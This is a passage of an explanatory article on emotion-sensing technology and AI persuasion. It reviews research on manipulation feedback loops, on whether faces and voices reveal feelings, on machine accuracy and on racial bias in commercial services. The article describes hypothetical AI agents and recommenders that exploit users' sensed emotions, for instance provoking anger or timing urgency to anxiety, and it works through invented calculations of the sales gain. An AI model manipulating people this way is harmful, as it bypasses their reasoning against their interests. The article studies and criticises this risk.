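# Real-time emotion sensing and AI persuasion

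## How emotion sensing could make a persuader stronger

Emotion sensing is the use of machines to infer a person's emotional state from their face, voice or bodily signals. It is part of affective computing, a field that the engineer Rosalind Picard named in 1997 and that also includes simulating emotion. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026) lists the usual inputs: facial movement, gesture, heartbeat, respiration, vocal characteristics, eye movement, skin conductance and, more recently, brain activity. Early systems worked mostly from still photographs of faces. Newer ones combine several inputs and run in real time, so a developer can use them during a conversation.

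A language model can take such readings into account in its next reply. Users of a tutor or a stress-management program may want this. The worry is that the operator of an agent meant to sell something or spread an opinion could use the same readings to find the words that persuade a particular listener.

### The feedback loop

*The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes this worry in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback. A thermostat compares the temperature of a house with a target and turns the heating up or down. In Rosenberg's analogy, the house is a person and the target is a sponsor's objective, such as a sale or a change of belief. Cameras and microphones replace the thermometer, and a conversational agent replaces the thermostat. The agent tries to influence the person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. A printed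 advertisement cannot do this, because its wording is fixed before anyone sees it. Rosenberg compares conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles" and social media targeting to buckshot, even though such targeting picks its audience more narrowly than print does.

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, imagines someone wearing augmented-reality glasses in a coffeehouse. The glasses add a virtual couple at the next table, whom the wearer takes for real customers, and the couple chat about the car they have just bought. Although the wearer never speaks, the couple move on to performance when the wearer's attention rises at a mention of the engine, and drop the subject of the sound system when it fades.

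Any conversation already gives a persuader feedback. A customer who types "too expensive" reveals a reaction without any sensor. Sensing could add the reactions that people keep to themselves or have not yet noticed. Evidence that chatbots persuade people therefore does not show that sensing makes them more persuasive.

Rosenberg gives three answers to the objection that human salespeople read their customers too. Software can detect facial movements, changes in blood flow and changes in pupil size that are too slight for a person to notice. A platform can also store which arguments worked on each person over many encounters. The customer cannot read the agent in return, because any emotion on its simulated face is fabricated. Only the first answer is about sensing. Rosenberg asks regulators in both papers to consider banning such loops, but neither paper reports an experiment on persuasion.

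The thermostat comparison is also imperfect, because a thermostat measures the temperature it controls, while a camera or heart-rate monitor does not measure agreement. The operator of a persuasive agent has to find out how the readings relate to agreement, if they do at all.

*From knowing too little to knowing too much*, by the philosopher Lydia Farina, treats the danger as a threat to autonomy. On Farina's account, people act autonomously when they can check their motives against their own beliefs and desires, and emotion plays a part in that check. Some theories hold that emotion makes a person's values salient. A stronger view holds that the emotion is the moral judgement and that reasoning supplies a justification afterwards. On either view, anyone who can cause an emotion can interfere with deliberation. Farina's example is a recommender system that an operator uses to maximise time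 on a platform. The system's records of past behaviour show that a certain user stays longer when angry, and which articles make that user angry, so it recommends those articles. This requires two learned links, one from content to emotion and one from emotion to behaviour.

Farina calls today's errors cases of "knowing too little" and argues that fixing them may produce cases of "knowing too much". The argument shows that this kind of manipulation is possible for some people on some occasions, which is all Farina claims. Experiments are needed to measure how large the effect would be.

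### From a signal to a reply

The loop has five steps. First, a device records a signal, such as video of a face or a series of heartbeats. Software then extracts features, which are a few numbers that summarise the recording. For a face, these are often "action units", the separate muscle movements listed in the Facial Action Coding System. For a voice, they may be pitch and loudness, and for the heart, how much its rate varies during one turn of the conversation.

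At the third step, designers can use a classifier to turn the features into a named state, such as "anxious", and give that name to the language model. Or they can give the model the numbers and let it interpret them. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach with heart-rate and pupil features, which it describes as "ambiguous contextual indicators". The model then produces a reply. Finally, the devices record the person's reaction, which becomes the input to the next turn.

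Mistakes can enter anywhere along this chain. A pupil also widens when the room darkens, and a heart speeds up on the stairs.

Designers who want a system to name a person's emotional state must also choose between categories, such as anger, fear and joy, and two scales. The scales are valence, which runs from negative to positive, and activation (many papers call it arousal), which runs from calm to excited. They can describe a mild or mixed feeling without forcing it into one category, but lose distinctions that might matter to a persuader. For example, anger and fear are both negative and highly activated, but a frightened customer may need a very different reply from an angry one.

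This choice reflects a dispute about what emotions are. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) sets out both sides. Basic emotion theory holds that evolution produced a small set of distinct emotions, each with its own function, physiology and characteristic signals shared across cultures. Its supporters agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust.

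According to the theory of constructed emotion, the brain assembles each emotion from the state of the body, the situation and concepts learned from past experience. If so, no type of emotion has a fixed facial expression or bodily pattern of its own.

If the first theory is right, software can detect fear from a characteristic facial pattern, but if the second is right, it needs a good deal of context, because the same scowl can mean different things in different people and settings. According to Prégent, developers of early face-based systems mostly built on basic emotion theory because it predicts fixed patterns that a program could match. The next section covers the evidence on whether faces show such patterns.

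### Persuasion, manipulation and two ways to measure success

A persuader can become stronger without becoming manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which leaves people free to weigh what they hear. Manipulation bypasses their capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. It always involves what the study calls process harm, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting belief or action goes against the person's interests.

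The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice, and emotion sensing can be used for both. If an agent detects a customer's anxiety and explains the refund terms more slowly, it is offering reasons better suited to that customer. If it waits for the same anxiety and then announces that the offer ends tonight, it is using the reading to cut the customer's reasoning short. Farina would draw the line elsewhere, because on Farina's account manipulation occurs when people wrongly lack access to the reasons behind the influence on them. Hidden sensing could then make even the patient explanation manipulative, if the customer doesn't know why the agent slowed down.

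Experiments also define success in two ways that are easy to confuse. Perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive people say a message or speaker was. Attitude change is how far their stated opinion moves between ratings taken before and after the message or conversation. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. But the people who rate a message highly may also be those who agree with it most, even when the message with the higher average rating changes fewer minds. A rise in perceived persuasiveness is therefore weak evidence that an agent changed opinions.

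### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a sensor could help. Suppose that 70% of a shopping assistant's users are calm and 30% are anxious, and the assistant can make one of two appeals. Appeal R gives reasons to buy and succeeds with 20% of calm users and 8% of anxious ones. Appeal C offers comfort and succeeds with 14% of calm users and 16% of anxious ones.

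Without a sensor the best policy is to use R on everyone:

0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.164, or 16.4%.

(Always using C would give 14.6%.) Now add a sensor that gives the right state with probability *a*, whether the user is calm or anxious, and let the assistant use R after a "calm" reading and C after an "anxious" one. Calm users then buy with probability 0.20*a* + 0.14(1 − *a*), and anxious users with probability 0.16*a* + 0.08(1 − *a*). Weighting the two groups by 0.7 and 0.3 gives

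success rate = 0.122 + 0.066*a*.

| Sensor accuracy *a* | Success rate | Difference from always using R (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 15.5% | −0.9 |
| 0.64 | 16.4% | about 0 |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | +0.4 |
| 0.8 | 17.5% | +1.1 |
| 0.9 | 18.1% | +1.7 |
| 1.0 (perfect) | 18.8% | +2.4 |

A sensor that is more accurate than chance can still reduce sales. Below an accuracy of about 0.64, the assistant would do better to ignore it, because most users are calm and even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. At *a* = 0.7, the sensor correctly flags 210 anxious people out of every 1,000 users and wrongly flags 210 calm ones. Comforting them raises the purchase rate by 8 percentage points in the first group and lowers it by 6 in the second, for a net gain of about four sales. A small experiment would not detect a gain of this size, but it would be worthwhile for a company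 with millions of customers.

The example also assumes that the best appeal differs between calm and anxious people. If R worked better on both, even a perfect sensor would add nothing. If anxious users tended to reveal their anxiety in what they typed, the assistant could get part of the gain from the text alone.

### A wrong label can still be useful

Emotion readings can make a persuader stronger even if they are invalid, as critics often argue they are. Suppose the sensor in the example is wrong every time, so that *a* = 0. An assistant that trusted its labels would succeed only 12.2% of the time. But if the developer trained the assistant on sales, without telling it what the labels mean, training would favour R after an "anxious" reading and C after a "calm" one. The assistant would then succeed 18.8% of the time, the same as with a perfect sensor. Only readings with an accuracy between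 about 0.36 and 0.64 are useless for this choice.

Whether the label "anxious" picks out anxious people is therefore a separate question from whether the reading helps predict what a person will do. A system trained on outcomes only needs readings that help it predict behavior, and it does not need emotion labels at all.

Some evidence suggests that facial movements can help predict whether someone will accept an offer. Rossi, Fasel and Sanfey (2011), in *Inscrutable games?*, filmed 60 people playing the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Software measured 12 facial action units and head movement between the offer and the reply. A classifier used these measurements directly, without first labelling emotions, and predicted the decision with 66% accuracy, where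 chance was 50%. Using separate classifiers for fair and unfair offers raised accuracy to 78%. However, fairness is itself a strong predictor of acceptance, and the paper does not report the accuracy of predictions based on fairness alone, so the facial and head measurements may account for only part of the 78%. The study also tested only prediction, and a persuader who knows that someone is about to refuse still does not know which other offer would have changed the answer.

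Other researchers have used people's reactions to train a system. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) maps facial features directly to reward values, the scores from which a machine learns a task, without first identifying emotions. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses recorded video calls, after which participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. A language model received each transcript, the final rating and descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice, and divided the rating among the speaker's turns. The researchers used these per-turn scores to train a reward model that takes only text as input, then used that model to train a chatbot.

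The finished chatbot has no camera, but it has learned from sensed reactions which kinds of sentence people respond well to, and it can use that on someone who is wearing no device. The gain from sensing was uneven. On calls from the same collection, judges picked the chatbot trained with listeners' signals as more positive 23.3% of the time, against 25.3% for a version trained on transcripts alone. On two other collections of dialogues, the version trained with signals did better on most measures. The training target was good feeling, not compliance, so these results don't demonstrate persuasion, although the researchers warn that agents which detect subtle cues could manipulate their users. Training on a record of who bought or signed, instead of on the rating, would need no new method.

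The argument from usefulness holds only where there is a lot of outcome data, and a pattern learned from one group of customers may fail with another. Still, it means that the cases in the following sections have to be judged on three separate questions. The first is whether the readings track what people feel. The second is whether an agent that receives the readings changes more minds than the same agent without them. The third is how the law applies, including whether rules written for machines that infer emotions cover a system that only predicts what a person will do.

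## Whether a face shows what a person feels

Most people believe they can tell from a face whether someone is happy, angry or afraid, and companies have built software on that belief. Microsoft once told customers on its website that emotions such as contempt and fear were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) quote this claim in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* as an example of the "common view", which they test against the published evidence.

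The lead author, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, is the best-known proponent of the theory of constructed emotion, but the five reviewers came from different theoretical traditions. They focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. Almost nobody in the field denies this. Researchers disagree about how much more often it happens, and whether it is often enough for an observer who sees only the face to name the feeling.

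### Four tests for reading a face

Someone who sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy is reasoning from an effect to its cause. That inference depends on how likely a smiling person is to be happy, but most experiments measure how often happy people smile. Because the two probabilities can differ widely, the review sets four tests that a facial movement has to pass before anyone calls it the expression of an emotion.

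Reliability is how often a facial movement appears when a person feels the associated emotion. If people usually frown when they are sad, frowning is a reliable sign of sadness. The review treats rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

Specificity is whether a facial movement appears only with a particular emotion. People scowl when angry, but also when confused or concentrating. A customer may scowl while reading the small print of a contract, and an agent that mistook this for anger would apologise unnecessarily.

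Generalisability is whether a result holds for other people and in other settings. Students who watch film clips in a laboratory may move their faces differently from people at work or in a small, remote community.

Validity is the hardest of the four, because it requires evidence that the person really was in the emotional state. A researcher can show participants a snake and assume that they feel fear, but some people like snakes. Participants can report their own feelings, though some lack the words or do not notice the feeling. Bodily measurements do not settle the matter either: in anger, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore end up comparing a face with somebody's judgement, and the review sets validity largely aside because so few studies address it. (The recitals of the EU AI Act list shortcomings in the other three as reasons to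 distrust emotion recognition.)

To assess reliability, Barrett and colleagues draw on a 2018 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes. The figure ranged from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion, so no emotion reached even the moderate band. The review gives no average for specificity because most studies do not report how often the face appeared without the emotion.

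That missing number matters a great deal to anyone who builds a sensor. Suppose a customer is angry in 10% of the moments of a conversation, scowls in 30% of those moments, and scowls in 5% of the others. Then

P(angry | scowl) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.40.

Six out of ten scowls would be false alarms, and the sensor would miss 70% of the angry moments. If the customer were angry only 2% of the time, the probability that a scowl meant anger would drop from 40% to 11%, even with the same face and software. These numbers are invented, although studies report that people scowl in close to 30% of angry moments. In a calm setting such as a shop, even a fairly specific sign of anger will usually be wrong.

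### One meta-analysis, two conclusions

Three years later, the same two researchers published *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), which pooled studies of the six emotions in three ways. The first analysis included only studies that had measured the full predicted expression with the Facial Action Coding System, and found an average co-occurrence of .13. The second also included partial expressions and other coding systems, and found an average of .23. If these are proportions, like the 22% in the review, people who felt an emotion made the full expression about one time in eight, and at least part of it a little under one time in four. The third analysis compared how intensely people said they felt the emotion with the intensity of the predicted expression, and found an average correlation of .30.

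The association was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results also varied more between samples than the averages suggest, and the paper treats this as a sign that a more complex account of facial expressions is needed. It concludes that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces. The same team produced both this figure and the 22% in the 2019 review from the same research literature, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

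The increase from .13 to .23 shows a trade-off that any sensor designer faces. One common definition of the full anger face combines a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips. Few angry people do all of this at once. A sensor that accepts the lowered brow alone will detect more of them, but it will also mistake more people squinting at a screen for angry ones.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, accept the calculations but reject the conclusion. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses reported in personality and social psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left studies of "amusement", and studies that follow the same person across several occasions, out of their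 main analysis of happiness. They argue that the association would be larger with a more comprehensive set of studies.

Much of the disagreement is about what "reliably" means. Witkower and colleagues use it for an association that is consistent and large for its field. Because behaviour has many causes, one that correlates at .30 with an outcome is worth explaining. Durán and Fernández-Dols, like Barrett and colleagues, ask whether the expression appears often enough to signal the emotion. Neither side has miscalculated, but a correlation of .30 is impressive by the first standard and poor by the second.

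The cut-offs are open to challenge too. The review takes its 70% cut-off from research on how people label photographs of faces and applies it to how people move their own faces. A supporter of basic emotion theory could reply that the theory never predicted such a rate. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who both support the theory, have written that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. Supporters also hold that people hide or exaggerate their feelings depending on who they are with, so someone who isn't scowling may be suppressing a scowl. These replies may defend the theory, but a camera still records the same face whether the person suppressed a scowl or had no urge to scowl.

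The complaint about excluded studies has more practical weight. Comparing different people confuses strong feelings with expressive faces, since some people grin at everything and others hardly move their faces. Following one person over time removes that difference, and an agent would do the same in a long conversation or over months of use. The averages may therefore understate how well a sensor could detect a familiar user's feelings, and are a better guide to how well it could detect a new user's.

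### What a correlation of .30 permits

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here 9%. Another way to picture it is to imagine an observer who sees how strongly a person's face shows the expected expression, and who has to guess whether that person's emotion is stronger or weaker than the median. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the share of correct guesses is

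1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π ≈ 0.597,

or about 60%, where a coin would give 50%. The shopping assistant in the earlier invented example needed a sensor that was right 64% of the time before it was worth using at all.

Measurement error may partly explain why the correlation is weak. If 30% of the variation in people's self-reports and 20% of the variation in the facial coding were random error, a measured correlation of .30 would correspond to an underlying one of about .40 (.30 divided by the square root of 0.7 × 0.8). The observer's success rate would then rise to 63%. Cleaner data would strengthen the case that faces and feelings are linked, but the face alone would still not be a good basis for judging one person at one moment.

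Facial expressions could be informative when averaged over many people, even though they would often mislead about any particular person. If an advertiser shows two commercials to a thousand viewers each and compares how much the two groups smile, most individual quirks will cancel out. A real-time persuasion agent can't average over many people, because it has to choose its next sentence for one person. It can collect many readings from that person, but if they habitually scowl while thinking, more readings will repeat the same mistake.

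### What actors do with a whole story

A classic way to study expressions is to give people a one-line situation, such as having been insulted, and ask them to pose the matching face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues (2021) suspected that such brief prompts produce stereotypes. They used 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given professional actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his Harley.

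The team asked 839 people to read the scenes without the pictures and rate how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. Three trained coders then recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved. To compare a pose with the predicted face, the researchers doubled the number of movements the two shared and divided by the number in the pose plus the number in the predicted face. For example, if an actor lowers the brow, tightens the lids and parts the lips, two of those three movements match the four-part anger face described above, so the score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.57. A perfect match would score 1, and scores from 0.4 to 0.7 counted as moderate.

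Only fear, happiness and surprise had both moderate reliability and moderate specificity, with median scores between 0.44 and 0.50. Awe had higher reliability, but only two scenes evoked it and its specificity was low. Actors scowled about 30% of the time when the scene called for anger, and half of all scowls occurred in scenes that did not call for anger. Restricting the analysis to the most intense scenes lowered specificity, possibly because intense scenes evoke several emotions at once.

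The study also tested how much observers rely on the face. Other participants rated the photographs, some with the scene and some without. Ratings of face and scene together followed those of the scene alone (median correlation 0.84) more closely than those of the face alone (0.66). The face did contribute, but it mattered more than the scene only for anger. Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* opens with a similar case, a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. The picture takes on a different emotional meaning once the viewer knows she has won.

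These are still photographs of people pretending, so they cannot show what anyone felt. A book of actors' portraits might also favour unusual expressions, which would exaggerate the variety. But the photographs are useful to compare with the meta-analysis. Surprise is one of the emotions that actors portray most conventionally, yet in the pooled studies of felt emotion it had the weakest link with its predicted expression. People seem to know what surprise is supposed to look like better than they display it when they feel it, and software trained on posed pictures will learn the conventional expression.

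### The case for shared expressions

Critics of the common view mostly test six fixed facial expressions. Keltner and the psychologist Alan Cowen, the view's most active defenders, no longer defend the six-expression version. Their semantic space theory holds that there are 20 or more kinds of emotion, and that people express them through voice, gaze and posture as well as the face. In this theory, "anger" and "fear" are real categories without sharp borders. If the theory is right, low scores for the six prototypes show that the prototypes were too crude, but not whether richer patterns would do better.

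Their most ambitious test was *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, published in *Nature* in 2021. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues at Google used one neural network to find 16 kinds of facial expression in about six million online videos from 144 countries, and other software to identify what was happening in each video. Each kind of expression went with particular situations, such as awe with fireworks and triumph with sport. About 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world.

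No laboratory study comes close to this one in scale or variety of everyday settings, and chance cannot explain the result. It is good evidence that people in different cultures make similar faces in similar situations. But the researchers did not ask anyone in the videos how they felt, and the network had learned its 16 categories from labels that English-speaking raters in India gave to other clips. A fan at a match may make a triumphant face out of joy, or because fans do that when the camera turns to them. The difference may not matter to a persuader, who can use a reading that predicts behaviour even if its label is wrong.

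Scientists wanted AI to settle the debate over how to classify emotions, but so far it has not, according to *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, November 2026). The article presents Barrett's explanation of why. Part of the difficulty is that an algorithm's answer depends on what its user has assumed beforehand.

*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, including Barrett, 2025) demonstrates this with brain scans instead of faces. An earlier team had scanned five people while each watched more than 2,000 short videos. For the same videos, the team used ratings on 34 emotion words that Cowen and Keltner had collected from other viewers. The team kept the parts of the brain whose activity the ratings predicted best, set an algorithm to sort each person's scans into 27 groups,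 and found that the groups matched the emotion categories. Westlin and colleagues instead estimated the number of groups from each person's data and got between 11 and 14. On average, two people's groups shared only 7% of their videos, and the groups had almost nothing in common with the emotion ratings.

The reanalysis is a fair warning about the original result, but it is weaker evidence against emotion categories than it looks. The new groups did not match ratings of pleasantness or of the videos' subject matter either, so the failure is not specific to words like "anger". The reanalysis also did not address the earlier team's other tests, which had predicted the ratings directly from brain activity.

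Other researchers have drawn the opposite lesson from AI. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) examined how language models and multimodal models, which also take in images, represent emotion. Single components of these representations often tracked both several related categories and a continuous scale. One correlated with anxiety, excitement and fear, for example. The paper presents this as compelling support for semantic space theory. But such models learn from what people write and record, so they may reproduce how people talk about emotion without showing what a face reveals. A recent article from Barrett's side, *The theory of constructed emotion*, calls the two rival theories irreconcilable because they rest on incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation. If so, a larger dataset will not settle which theory is correct.

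### How well machines read faces

Whether emotion-sensing software works depends on whether it is measuring a facial movement or naming an emotion. AFFDEX, a widely available commercial program, does both. *The influence of conscientiousness and context on the emotional response during understanding* describes how the program uses an ordinary camera to measure changes around the eyebrows, eyes and lips, then combines them into seven labels: anger, sadness, disgust, contempt, fear, joy and confusion.

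Programs measure facial movements well in good conditions. Barrett and colleagues report that programs agree with expert coders more than 90% of the time if the face is well lit, unobstructed, turned to the camera and posed. In a 2017 competition on less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%. Even that figure overstates how well the programs detect movement, since most muscles are at rest in most pictures and a program can score well by reporting no movement. A stricter measure, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of a program's detections that are correct with the share of real movements that it finds. No entrant scored as high as 0.65 on it. Barrett and colleagues expected such programs to improve, but Le Mau and colleagues still used human coders for the actors' photographs in 2021 because they found that software consistently got certain movements wrong.

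Published accuracies for naming emotions can look excellent. *Spiking neurons-based facial emotion recognition* cites a model that scored 99.52% and 96.51% on two well-known collections of faces. The people in one of them, Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces, were directed to pose each emotion, which helps explain the high accuracy. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) notes that accuracies of up to 96.8% come from tests in which every face shows either one basic emotion or none. Models trained on such faces learn extreme, textbook expressions, which rarely occur in real life.

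Everyday pictures are harder to classify, partly because human annotators often disagree about them. In 2017, Ali Mollahosseini, Behzad Hasani and Mohammad Mahoor released AffectNet, which contains several hundred thousand faces from the web, labelled by human annotators. On a sample of 36,000 faces that two annotators had both labelled, they agreed on only 60.7%. No program can match both annotators more often than they match each other. By 2024, the better specialised programs matched the official label on roughly two thirds of the test images when choosing among seven categories. Random guessing would match one in seven, so these programs have learned a lot about how faces look to annotators, but nobody recorded what the people in the pictures felt.

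General-purpose models now do the same task without special training. In a 2025 study, Benjamin Nelson and colleagues showed posed photographs of actors to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first two came close to human raters in matching the intended emotion, though the models tended to mistake fear for surprise. Later models are far more capable and may well do better. But matching posed labels more closely would not show whether they can detect felt emotion, and even a more intelligent model cannot recover information that a face does not contain. A multimodal model's more promising advantage is that it can also use the conversation and the surroundings. The actors' study suggests that people mostly use this kind of context themselves.

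Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, write that uncertainty remains high after three decades of work. They attribute part of this to sorting emotions into categories, and recommend continuous scales such as valence and activation instead. Scales would probably reduce some of the disagreement among annotators, but the machine would still learn onlookers' judgements, such as how "pleasant" a smile looks to them.

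Errors also affect some groups more than others. In 2018 Lauren Rhue, a researcher in information systems, submitted 400 photographs of professional basketball players to two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, and the gap closed as smiles widened. Both products may have changed since then, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current software. But this kind of error does not cancel out over many readings as random errors do. A sales agent with this fault would repeatedly treat Black customers as hostile. If it adapted its tone to the reading, it might annoy them and take their annoyance as confirmation.

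### Detecting a smile and inferring happiness

Smiles are probably the expression that machines detect best, and they show most clearly that a person's expression may not match their feelings. In a Duchenne smile, the corners of the lips and the cheeks rise, and the skin beside the eyes wrinkles. Experiments that Barrett and colleagues cite show that people can produce this smile on purpose when they are not happy, although psychologists long took it as the mark of genuine happiness. Even if a sensor detected every Duchenne smile correctly, inferring happiness from those smiles could still be wrong for some people.

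In 2020 a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when an employee smiled, according to Northeastern Global News. The system may have detected smiles perfectly, but it also gave employees a reason to smile whether or not they were happy. Customers might similarly learn to feign reluctance if an agent gave better offers to people who looked reluctant.

The article also reports that in 2005 researchers ran the Mona Lisa through emotion recognition software, which rated her 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The figures add up to 100 because the program divided its score among its labels. They don't measure amounts of feeling, since a painting has none. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), a paper about an art installation that shows visitors this process, calls such a label "a physical measurement, renamed as an emotion".

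The renaming would be legitimate if someone had checked the measurement against what people felt. Collections of web images can't provide this check because the people in them never reported their feelings. Some psychologists do gather the necessary data. In *More than just smiling*, a study of 22 positive emotions, participants rated how intensely they felt the target emotion from 1 to 7, and the researchers coded their facial movements separately. A company that sells a happiness detector would need such data from people like its intended users, in situations like those where they would use it. Without that data, its accuracy figure measures only how often the software agrees with an onlooker.

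## Voice models tested against speakers' own reports

Voice software, like face software, mostly learns from observers' labels, but a few speech collections also include speakers' own ratings of their emotions. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on listeners' labels from one collection, then compared the models' predictions with speakers' self-reports from two others.

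### Three collections and a measure of agreement

The training data came from MSP-Podcast, which holds 237 hours of unscripted podcast speech by 2,172 people, cut into 151,654 segments. Observers rated each segment for activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive).

MuSE (Multimodal Stressed Emotion) contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. Speakers rated their own activation and valence after each monologue. Observers rated the same recordings in segments of about 12 seconds.

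IEMOCAP consists of acted conversations. The speakers rated their own emotions for 2,411 segments, but only after watching the recordings. They could draw on their memory of the scene as well as what any observer would see and hear, so their ratings mix self-report with observation. El-Tawil and colleagues know of no other speech collections with self-reports on these scales.

They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

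CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ratings, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages. A constant error lowers the CCC but not the ordinary correlation. If a model's predictions are always one point higher than the speakers' ratings, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 2 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.67. A model that gives everyone the same score has a CCC of 0.

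### Agreement with listeners and with speakers

The researchers trained one model on sound and two on transcripts. The table gives the sound model's results and, for comparison, the agreement between observers and speakers.

| Collection and scale | Sound model and observers | Sound model and speakers | Observers and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | 0.48 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
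| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

On MuSE, the model predicted fairly well how excited speakers sounded to observers, but its predictions had almost no relation to how excited the speakers said they felt. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because the model rated short segments for the comparison with observers and whole monologues for the comparison with speakers. But when the team averaged the model's segment scores over each monologue, agreement with the speakers was still about zero (−0.04).

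The last column explains most of this. The human observers did not agree with the speakers about activation either, so a model that copied the observers perfectly would also have failed. More podcasts with the same kind of label would not help. For valence on IEMOCAP, however, the observers came close to the speakers' ratings and the model did not, so better software could do much better.

To try to improve the results, the team trained the models further on IEMOCAP's self-reports and tested them on MuSE. The best text model improved slightly on valence, from 0.32 to 0.34, and reached 0.13 on activation. The sound model's score for valence fell from 0.26 to 0.04, probably because IEMOCAP's acted speech is a poor guide to MuSE's natural monologues.

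The voice may still carry some trace of felt activation. A MuSE speaker gave one rating for two minutes of talk, and the feeling may have changed in that time. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's "fairly calm" may be another's "excited". Such differences count as errors in the CCC. The experiment did not test a system that had learned one person's habits.

### Statements that matter to the speaker

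The most encouraging result concerns valence. El-Tawil and colleagues suspected that people show their feelings more openly when they talk about something that matters to them. They had gpt-oss-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, rate the personal significance of each sample from 1 to 5, using criteria such as whether the speaker was describing a real or hypothetical event. The model also estimated valence from the transcripts, without extra training.

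On MuSE, agreement between the estimates and the speakers' own ratings was 0.8 for samples at the highest level of significance and 0.49 at the level below. On IEMOCAP, it was 0.7 and 0.65 at the same two levels. At the two lowest levels, agreement was near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP. Across all MuSE samples, the models' agreement with self-reported valence was only about 0.3.

The 0.8 calls for caution because a single language model supplied both the significance ratings and the best predictions. It may have given high ratings to statements whose emotion was plain from the words, which are also the easiest to predict. The researchers checked a random tenth of the ratings for obvious mistakes but had no expert ratings to compare them with. They also note that significance hardly correlated with valence (0.01 on MuSE). That doesn't rule out this bias, since very happy and very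 unhappy statements may both have received high ratings and cancelled each other out in the correlation.

A group with many statements of both kinds would also have a wider spread of valence, which raises the CCC by itself. For example, a model whose random errors have a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.67 on statements whose true valence has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.33 on statements with half that spread.

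Even taken at face value, the result is not strong evidence that microphones improve emotion sensing, because the 0.8 came from a model that received no sound. If a caller says that her father has just died, the words convey the valence, and a text chatbot would have them too. A microphone mainly adds information about activation, and the sound model's activation estimates matched a listener's impression but not the speaker's own report. That impression may still help a sales agent predict who will buy.

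### Intended, perceived and felt emotion

In acted speech, a label can also mean the emotion the speaker was asked to perform. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, separated this emotion from the one listeners heard. They used Emozionalmente, a collection of 6,902 Italian clips in which 431 people acted out six emotions or a neutral tone. Five listeners then judged each clip.

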